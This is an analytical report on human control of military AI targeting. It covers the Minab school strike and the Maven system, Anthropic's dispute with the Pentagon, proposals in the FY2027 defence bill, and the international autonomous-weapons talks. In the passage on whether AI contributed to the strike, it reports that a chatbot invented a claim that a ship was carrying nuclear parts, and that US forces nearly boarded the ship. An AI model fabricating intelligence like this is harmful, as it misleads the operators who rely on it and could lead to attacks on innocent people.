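| Twenty analysts check all 1,000 over 20 eight-hour days before the war | 3.2 hours |

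Adding reviewers doesn't give more time to a commander who must approve every target personally. He still has 86 seconds for each one, but he can use them to read a summary of the reviewers' work, as the F-16 pilot relied on the staff who had studied the compound.

Batches make the figure harder to interpret. A commander who approves 50 packages of 20 targets has nearly 29 minutes for each package. He could spend 86 seconds on every file, or 14 minutes on each of two doubtful targets and approve the other 18 with almost no review. The second method is probably better if somebody has correctly identified the doubtful targets. But a target with a neat file may not look doubtful, even if its photograph is seven years old.

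The number of people who approved targets for Iran and the way they divided the work are not public, so nobody can calculate the real review time from Kurilla's figure. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence. He may well be right, but he gave no number.

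Even a better figure for review time would not measure human control, because an officer who spends 20 minutes rereading the program's summary may learn less than one who spends 20 seconds on a recent drone image. The reviewer also needs the authority to refuse and a commander who won't treat each refusal as a delay. The best-documented mistake of the war originated years before anyone was under time pressure.

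### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor counts 156 civilians killed, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. Several news organisations have cited US officials who confirmed that the missiles were American. President Trump said in March that he thought Iran had hit the school, and his administration has not publicly accepted responsibility.

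The school building stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis reported by Air Force Times. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps, but the US targeting database still listed the site as military.

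*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting that an analyst saw changes at the site as early as 2019. The analyst recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the main targeting database, and the people who planned the strike never received the note. Staff reviewed the site several more times without correcting the entry. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and that its automated replacement is years late.

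Commanders also had a later chance to catch the error. According to CNN's sources in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), 25 senators pointed out that the administration had spent weeks planning. Checking a map for the school would have taken a few hours at most.

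In September a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target (quoted in Torpey). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack that was reckless about the risk of hitting civilians.

### Whether AI contributed

Early suspicion over the deadly strike on a school in Iran fell on AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) was the first detailed reply. It cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said the compound would have been a deliberate target, chosen in advance from a list that the United States has built up over decades. Human reviewers normally check such targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice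 something odd, they can ask for computer vision to compare old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because even an internet search could have found the school.

In June 2026, a US Army officer also judged in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* that AI was not the likely source of the failure.

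Officials who described the unreleased Pentagon review to Bloomberg in September said that staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and that it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it isn't clear why. The officials listed this over-reliance as one of several failures, alongside the bad intelligence and the old images. Palantir, which makes Maven, said that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

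The two accounts are about different things, and both could be right. No public evidence shows that a model labelled the school a naval base. People had done that long before, and their label remained in the database. AI may have carried the old label onto a list of recommendations that looked more thoroughly checked than it was. If so, staff showed automation bias by omission, taking the absence of an alert as a sign that the record was sound.

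That explanation is hard to reconcile with CNN's. If the commanders could see the warnings, they ignored them. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes the alerts as built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. Perhaps senior officers saw them there and Maven's users did not. Bad decisions by commanders and a badly designed connection between two systems need different remedies, and only the full investigation could settle which mattered more.

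Torpey reports that a special operations analyst used a chatbot, which generated a false claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. US forces nearly boarded the ship. The error came from the chatbot itself, whereas the false entry about Minab was already in the files.

### Checks that could have helped

A legal review limited to whether Maven was a weapon, or whether an officer approved each strike, would probably have missed the problem in Minab. Testers could have caught it by planting a few outdated sites among valid ones and checking whether the system flagged them or the staff noticed them. After the strike, Palantir added features that check for reasons to disqualify a target and for inconsistencies that reviewers missed. According to a person familiar with the work, the features have already caught some anomalies.

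Militaries have to ask for such features, but Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that they rarely do. In his experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that merely copies existing tasks can make the same error faster.

Training should have corrected the belief that Maven would flag stale records. Officers need to know both which mistakes a program makes and which checks it does not perform, and an exercise like the one with the old launcher beside the farm would have taught them this. But more training for users would not have stopped a commander from overriding a warning that worked. To guard against that, the force could require the commander to record his reasons and get the agreement of someone who doesn't answer to him.

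The staff most likely to object to a target had mostly gone. Torpey reports that teams working to reduce civilian harm had shrunk by about 90% across the department, to fewer than 20 people, and from ten people to one at Central Command. None of them reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched. *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (ScheerPost, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon's Inspector General found the department had systematically failed to implement its measures on civilian harm. Requiring a specialist's advice offers little protection if one specialist has to cover 1,000 targets.

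The officers' account of Lavender suggests a different failure, in which the army tested the program, at least on a sample, but then used the result to justify dropping the checks. A 10% error rate should have led to conditions, such as a second source for each name or a ban on attacks on people in their homes. The test measured the program without the officer, so it could not show that 20 seconds of review was enough.

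### Systems that start actions themselves

The new edition of the US joint targeting doctrine could change what approval means, because AI would start some steps with a person supervising. Bloomberg reported on the unpublished document in June 2026. According to Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), the document also says that the speed of future wars and adversaries' success with AI may require fully autonomous systems. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in making American policy look alarming, so its wording deserves some caution. But the article includes a Joint Staff spokesperson's reply that the changes came from years of study and drew on lessons from a range of situations.

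The risk of letting AI start an action without an order depends on the action. A program that sent a drone to take another picture of a school would have been very useful in Minab, but one that passes a target to a missile crew unless somebody objects is far riskier. If an officer who must approve each step is distracted, the step is delayed, but if the officer only monitors, it goes ahead. At 1,000 targets a day, an officer monitoring all of them alone would have 86 seconds for each to notice a problem, find the evidence and intervene.

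### Hegseth and Bradley

Hegseth and Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, both say that people make the decisions. They differ publicly on how much confidence in a system is needed before using it. In his January strategy, Hegseth treats slowness as the greater danger. At a special forces conference in Tampa in May 2026, Bradley called for a "reality check" on AI in combat, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Have to be very careful’* (2026).

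In an Associated Press report carried by Sentinel Colorado, Bradley foresees AI choosing which targets to strike, but says people must first be confident that it will use force only where they want it used. In Task & Purpose, he promises that there will "always be a human in the loop of that delivery of violence" and compares the situation to that of the first person to throw a stone from a sling, who had to trust that it would hit its target.

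The comparison fits the tank hunter, whose commander also can't call it back, but it fits Minab less well. The missiles appear to have hit the building on the target list, so confidence in the weapon would have been justified, and the mistake was in the list. Bradley's test is still stricter than Hegseth's assurance, because a commander can truthfully say that a human approved the school as a target, but not that the violence went only where he meant it to go.

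### What secrecy hides

Israel has not published how it set Lavender's threshold, how often analysts rejected a name, or what their independent examinations consisted of. Central Command has not said who approved the school as a target, what Maven displayed about it, or whether staff carried out the optional vetting that checks the intelligence behind a target. The number of other sites among the thousands with records as old is also not public. Without that number and a comparable one from earlier wars, nobody can say whether AI has made American targeting more accurate or less.

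The Pentagon's report on Minab has existed in some form since April. The White House had promised that the department would release it in full, and by June a Senate committee had voted to limit Hegseth's travel money until he released it, according to Amnesty International USA. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) said the Pentagon planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections. The elections took place on 3 November, but the Pentagon still had not released the findings when O'Connor wrote on 26 November.

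Central Command kept the findings from its own side. Some secrecy during a war is reasonable, because a full account would show Iran how the United States finds its targets, but that doesn't explain this restriction. CNN's sources told Cohen that Central Command had given only a handful of officers access to the investigators' interviews and that, as of early July, nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that review. Meanwhile, commanders still launching strikes on Iran could not use the interviews to avoid making the same mistake.

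## Limits set by suppliers, legislatures and international agreements

The Pentagon wrote most of the American checks described so far, and it can waive or rewrite many of them. Outside the armed forces, a company can refuse to sell a model for certain uses, a legislature can pass a law, and governments can make agreements with each other. Companies, legislatures and governments all tried to limit military AI in 2026, and the most bitter dispute involved a company.

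### Anthropic's two exceptions

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four American AI developers, first OpenAI and then Anthropic, Google and xAI. Companies sell such models under terms of use, and Anthropic insisted that its terms exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Liang (2026) recounts in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that on 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop the exclusions.

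Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 26 February that autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He objected to using current models in them because he thought the models were not reliable enough, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve them. On surveillance, he argued that AI can combine scattered, individually harmless records into a picture of anyone's life, and that the law has not caught up.

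The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in doing either, and objected to a supplier having any say at all. It argued that an elected government is responsible for how the country fights, and that an officer in the middle of an operation shouldn't have to wonder whether a company approves. This is a serious argument, because nobody elected Amodei and his successor may have worse judgment.

But "lawful" is a weak limit on autonomous weapons, because American law has few provisions specific to them. Directive 3000.09 would allow the tank hunter after a senior review, and the department can rewrite the directive. The Pentagon would have given up little except the principle by accepting the exception, if it really had no plans to put Anthropic's model Claude in such a weapon.

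On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems. The label threatened Anthropic's business with other defence contractors as well as with the Pentagon. Liang describes the department's actions in February and March as coercive and unprecedented. The Pentagon was still using Claude alongside the Maven Smart System when the war with Iran began on 28 February.

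Anthropic sued in March. Later that month Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its speech. In April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation, made under another law, while it considered the case. Both interim rulings concerned how the government may treat a company that disagrees with it, and neither gave suppliers a right to sell to the Pentagon on their own terms.

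Anthropic's exceptions also did not cover most of the software discussed in this report. They did not apply to programs that help a person choose targets, so an officer could have used Claude to rank 40 suspected launchers without breaching them.

### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the order against Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but published contract language that barred using its system to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Department policy doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so read literally, this language prohibits very little that the directive allows, although it sounds close to what Anthropic wanted.

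A technical condition in the same agreement may matter more. OpenAI said its models would run only in the cloud, on servers in data centres, and not on devices in the field. A munition that must keep searching for targets after the enemy jams its radio link can't depend on a distant server. However, a headquarters could still easily use a cloud model to produce the ranked list.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, agreed to any lawful use. So by the end of February the Pentagon had at least two replacements for the supplier that had refused.

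In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on the Pentagon's Project Maven. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies, including Palantir. Google removed the weapons exclusion in February 2025.

A supplier can act faster than a legislature because it can change its terms in an afternoon, and it may know the model's faults better than anyone in government. Its refusal has the most effect when no rival has an equally good product, or when replacing the product would take months. That leverage rarely lasts, because a rival may accept the contract or the military may run a model that anyone can download. The supplier's owners and managers also change their minds, and people living near a target have no way to hold them to a promise.

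### The memorandum's clauses on suppliers

The presidential memorandum of June 2026 is meant to reduce this leverage by preventing suppliers from disabling systems on which the armed forces depend. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the government's policy.

A supplier can keep control of a model after selling access to it. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier can cut off a customer. It can also change the model's behavior with an update, or train the model to refuse certain requests. If the military has its own copy on its own machines, the supplier can't switch it off remotely, but the model may still refuse requests it was trained to refuse.

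The valley example shows the case for the clause on disabling systems. Suppose the launchers are firing at the port and the supplier decides that the headquarters has breached its terms. If the supplier cuts off the ranking program that morning, analysts go back to finding ten targets a day by hand instead of 40, and more missiles hit the port. No army should let a company lawyer far from the war make a decision that belongs to a commander.

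A clause that forbids suppliers from disabling fielded systems is hard to apply when a supplier finds a dangerous fault. Its engineers might learn that a recent update misidentifies harvesters as launchers, and want to withdraw the model at once. A government that applied the clause strictly could treat this as a breach, so the company might hesitate when acting quickly would save lives. A sensible contract would require the supplier to warn the headquarters immediately, let the commander decide whether to stop using the model, and provide the previous version as a fallback.

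The clause on ending contracts works mostly as a threat. The word "repeatedly" suggests that one disagreement is not enough to end a contract, but a company with large government sales may stop asking for limits long before an agency acts. Ending a contract also hurts the Pentagon, which loses a model its staff have learned to use. The clause can't make a company bid for the work.

The Pentagon argued that elected officials should set the limits on military AI. That argument supports limits set by Congress at least as much as limits set by the defence secretary.

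### The House text and software that recommends targets

Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year for more than six decades. The act approves military spending and sets rules for the Pentagon. Because it passes every year, members attach proposals to it that might fail as separate bills. The House and Senate armed services committees each write a version, and negotiators then agree on a final one. For fiscal year 2027, the House committee approved its text on 5 June 2026 and the Senate committee approved its own on 10 June.

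The House text deals most directly with software like the officer's ranking program. It would require the Pentagon to establish or revise guidelines for AI systems intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The text names planning, target development, weaponeering (matching a munition to a target) and recommendations to attack.

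Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine this would be a "big change". He said planners used to ask software how to hit a given target, but now they also ask it to choose the targets and weapons and then assemble the plan. In a traditional planning staff, people with different expertise check each other, and Clark doubts that anyone can follow how a model weighs the same considerations.

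The House text leaves the contents of the guidelines to the Pentagon, which is its weakness. Liang describes it as sparer than the Senate version and more deferential to the department. A requirement that officers "use care" would arguably satisfy it. The phrase "materially influence" is also very broad, since a weather forecast can materially influence an air strike. The Pentagon would need several levels of scrutiny, with the strictest for programs that nominate or rank particular targets.

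Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general and the service's former chief information officer, supports legislative oversight of such systems, but he told the magazine that the hard part would be loosening restrictions in time as the tools improve. He may be right that Congress would be slow, though Pentagon guidelines are far easier to loosen than a statute.

### The Senate text on judgment and responsibility

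The Senate committee wrote more of the rules itself. Its text keeps the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. According to Liang, it then gives these phrases some content. A covered system would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise it;
- include a way to intervene or end its operation;
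- have fail-safe mechanisms that let people take manual control;
- give its controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets;
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and department policy.

Applied literally, this list is much stricter than the directive. The tank hunter's commander can't watch it, recall it or take over its controls during its 40 minutes in the air, so it would fail at least three of the requirements. A senior review under the current directive could still approve it. A Pentagon lawyer might argue that a built-in time limit counts as a way to end the operation, but it's hard to see how the commander could supervise a weapon she can't watch.

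The requirement to keep records would help after a mistake. In the exercise with the old launcher, the screen showed when the program had last recalculated its ranking but hid the age of the photograph. A record of the underlying data would include when the photograph was taken, so investigators could find the error in minutes. The record would prevent a strike only if somebody looked at it beforehand.

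The text would also write the senior review into law, so a defence secretary could no longer drop it by issuing a new directive. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that covered systems work as expected in realistic conditions and against enemies that adapt. That work suits an office with independent testers, but the Pentagon's budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, and without the staff to do the work, the office would sign off on systems with little testing.

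Most of this language came from a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into its draft. The draft also included much of a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes his aim as keeping authority over lethal force with humans. None of the sponsors was trying to keep autonomous weapons out of service. The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and recommended a new command for robotic and autonomous systems.

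The draft is firmer on nuclear weapons, prohibiting the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate one. It does not prohibit using AI to choose nuclear targets, although Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed that ban in a separate bill. A model could therefore help decide which cities or bases go on a target list, as long as a person decided whether to fire.

The Senate and House texts would work better together. The Senate's requirements for supervision and manual control suit a weapon, but they poorly suit a program that sends an officer a list, because he can stop using the program at any time and still not understand it. The House text covers that program but sets no minimum requirements. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, see important gaps in civilian protection despite the steps members of Congress were taking.

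### Learning from near misses

The Senate committee also wanted an incident repository, a collection of data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are the most valuable part, because there are so many more of them than disasters. The invented ethics assessment of the ranking program shows the difference. Each daily list contained two civilian vehicles, and the checks left an average of 0.1 wrongly approved:

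errors caught on each list: 2 − 0.1 = 1.9
errors caught for each one missed: 1.9 / 0.1 = 19

In a month the staff would catch 57 errors and miss about three. If 40 of the 57 involved harvesters, the supplier would know what to fix without waiting to learn which vehicles had burned.

Such a repository should record events like the chatbot's false report that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese-flagged ship. Without a repository, other units may learn of such cases only from newspapers, if at all.

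People have to be willing to report near misses, though. A headquarters that records 57 looks worse than one that records none, even if the second has stopped checking. Aviation safety systems deal with this by protecting pilots who report their own mistakes. A military repository would need similar protection for people who report, and the suppliers and testers who can fix a fault would need access to the reports.

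The draft also includes a request from Kelly and the Republican senator Tom Cotton that the Pentagon assess whether relying on AI erodes essential skills.

### The bill in December 2026

On 8 December 2026 the House committee published the final text of the defence act for fiscal year 2027 (*HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, Smith, 2026). *What's in the $1.15 trillion National Defense Authorization Act?* (Carter, 2026) reports that the bill matches Trump's request for defence spending but leaves out a further $350 billion that the White House wanted through a separate kind of funding. Both chambers still had to pass the bill and the president had to sign it before it could become law.

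The final version replaces both June texts. Negotiators often soften or drop provisions that only one committee wanted, so the June provisions on human judgment, recommendation software and incidents show each committee's position, not the Pentagon's existing duties.

Congress is buying autonomous systems while it debates how to control them. Some headings in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) relate to earlier problems. One covers the "availability of annual reports" from the operational test office, which had removed its public reports from its website. Others cover autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels and standards for autonomous defences against small drones.

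An act of Congress binds the Pentagon in a way that a company's terms cannot, and Congress controls the money. But Congress depends on the Pentagon for information. Months after the strike on the school in Minab, senators were still threatening Hegseth's travel budget to get the report on the strike. An annual bill is also slow when the Pentagon wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of release.

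Other legislatures have often left military AI out of their laws. The European Union's AI Act, probably the best-known general law on AI, exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### The Political Declaration of 2023

American statutes do not limit what other countries do. The United States tried to influence them with the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of shared promises that it launched in February 2023 and revised that November. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia have not.

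The commitments resemble the Pentagon's rules. States should take appropriate steps, such as legal reviews, to ensure that their use of military AI complies with international law. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with high-consequence applications, including weapons. People who use a system or approve its use should have enough training to understand its capabilities and limits, make judgments that fit the situation, and reduce the risk of automation bias. Other commitments cover testing, unintended bias, documentation, well-defined uses, and the ability to switch off a system that does not behave as intended.

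The declaration's one large advantage over Directive 3000.09 is that it explicitly covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. A state that took it seriously would train the officer who uses the ranked list and have a senior official oversee the program. The declaration also recognises that training has to address automation bias, which many national rules on weapons don't.

The declaration is weak because states face no consequences for ignoring it. It isn't binding, creates no inspectors and lets each government decide what counts as appropriate. The November revision also dropped the first version's promise of human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Still, a junior defence ministry official can point to her government's signature when asking for a training budget, and the declaration gives small armed forces without a policy a reasonable outline of one.

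### The REAIM summits

The declaration first appeared at a summit in The Hague on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). REAIM summits bring together governments, companies and researchers to discuss military AI in general, including software that advises commanders. The Hague summit produced a call to action that the United States and China supported. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed "blueprint", but China did not.

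At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, lists the United States, China, Russia and Israel among the powers that did not sign. It quotes Horowitz's warning that negotiations risk becoming disconnected from what is happening on the ground.

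That warning is partly right, because agreements among states with few advanced systems won't change how the largest armed forces fight. But the wider problem at A Coruña was that the United States declined to sign even a voluntary text, after promoting voluntary commitments for years as the practical alternative to a treaty. Governments that had accepted this argument for voluntary commitments now have less reason to believe it.

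### The Red Cross proposals

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people directly (*A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). For all other autonomous weapons, the treaty would limit the types of target, the area, duration and scale of use, and the situations in which forces may use them.

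In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) proposed a further rule that would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature". Under the law of war, an object can be a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank is one by nature, but a bakery lorry becomes one by use if soldiers fill it with ammunition. A sensor can compare shapes but can't determine why a lorry is on the road, so the proposal would leave decisions about the lorry to humans.

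The tank hunter could probably be used under these rules. It attacks one model of tank, which is a military objective by nature, and its commander has already limited the area and the time. The ICRC would want testers to show that the weapon's effects are predictable, and states would have to decide whether 40 minutes over 100 square kilometres is too much. The limit on situations might allow the weapon over a desert but forbid it over a farming valley. A sentry gun that selects intruders on foot would be illegal, however well it worked.

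Armed forces have an obvious objection to the ICRC's proposal that autonomous weapons target only objects that are military by nature. Many fighters mount rocket launchers or machine guns on ordinary pickup trucks, and an enemy that knew of the rule could use these vehicles to avoid autonomous weapons. The rule may still be justified, since civilians drive the same pickups and soldiers could attack the armed ones with weapons that a person aims. But the ICRC is asking states not to use autonomous weapons against some targets that they may lawfully attack.

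The ICRC's best precedent is the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed to before such weapons became widespread. The ban shows that early action can work, but the comparison makes the ICRC's proposal look a little more achievable than it is, because armies had other ways to do what a blinding laser does. They will be much more reluctant to give up autonomy, which could let one soldier direct many weapons and keep those weapons working when the radio fails. The ICRC itself says autonomous weapons already exist and are spreading fast, so it is mostly too late to ban them before anyone has them.

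### Three years of text in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty that contains the laser ban. Its 128 parties, which include the major military powers, decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. This rule also makes the treaty attractive to those powers, because other states cannot outvote them.

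A group of government experts worked on a draft over 30 days of formal meetings from 2024 to 2026 and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the preparatory meeting a week later, records how the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the result. The agreed elements include a description of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement for control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, and provisions on responsibility.

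Using both "control" and "judgment" looks like a compromise between the two camps described earlier. Italy's delegate noted that people may exercise them directly or indirectly. A commander who launches a tank hunter after careful planning could argue that she has exercised both, and a government that prefers not to define either term could make the same argument.

Negotiators removed much from the draft to get everyone to agree. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version drops references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also refers only to the law of war, whereas an earlier draft covered all international law, including human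 rights law. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute. The chair's summary still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, which partly preserves the idea of predictability.

The American delegate praised the result in the same meeting, especially the passages on control and judgment, but said the group needed more time on how existing law applies and on when a modified weapon needs a new review. France also listed the review of modified systems as missing, along with limits on how far a weapon may change its own mission settings. These gaps matter for a model that engineers retrain overnight.

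### The decision of 21 November

The experts' report left the next step to the CCW's review conference in November. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) sought a binding protocol. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes their plan for 25 days of negotiations and a draft in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the relevant committee, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, but that majority could not overrule any country in the CCW.

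On 21 November the conference gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to write an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), states put off deciding whether the text will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished.

The United States favoured voluntary norms over an immediate treaty. At the preparatory meeting its delegate had said that the work would almost certainly need a mandate of several years, with more sessions each year, and had suggested subgroups for particular legal and technical questions. Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing law governs the technology. In September its delegate had gone further, saying that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war and that each state should choose its own forms of human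 control. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

Swiss diplomats, who presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. Both reactions are reasonable. The group now has a deadline and must produce a text, whereas earlier mandates asked only for elements of one. But delegates will negotiate the wording without knowing whether it will be binding. A government might accept a strict limit on area and duration in a voluntary framework, then demand its removal if the others want a binding protocol.

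If consensus fails again in 2028, the states that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty could be stricter and would be finished sooner. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine or cluster munitions treaty, and several of Russia's neighbours have recently left the landmine one because they fear an invasion. Even so, many armed forces gave up the weapons and some manufacturers stopped making them. South Africa and India warned in September against moving the talks, because they want the major powers to keep taking part.

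### Software outside the talks

Any agreement reached in Geneva is unlikely to cover the program that ranks 40 targets. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025), a draft by the experts, described an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The program does not fit this description because the officer's approval is an intervention and the program has no weapon attached. The Red Cross limits on area, duration and types of target also apply only to weapons, so they would not cover Lavender or most uses of the Maven Smart System.

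A connected system could come closer to meeting the definition. Suppose a program finds a vehicle, ranks it and passes it to a missile battery, which fires unless somebody objects within two minutes. The program and the battery arguably form one integrated combination, and an officer who stays silent hasn't intervened. Drafters could settle this by specifying that an unused chance to object does not count as human intervention. If they don't, states will disagree about whether the definition covers such systems, which faster targeting encourages.

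SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, suggested that states may be missing an opportunity to align the autonomous weapons talks with wider discussions on military AI. A practical reason to keep them separate is that adding every planning tool to a negotiation that took three years over a draft on weapons could easily make it fail. But the stricter rules would then apply where fewer decisions are made. A government could accept every Red Cross limit on autonomous weapons and still let the officer who reviews each target list approve a name in 20 seconds.
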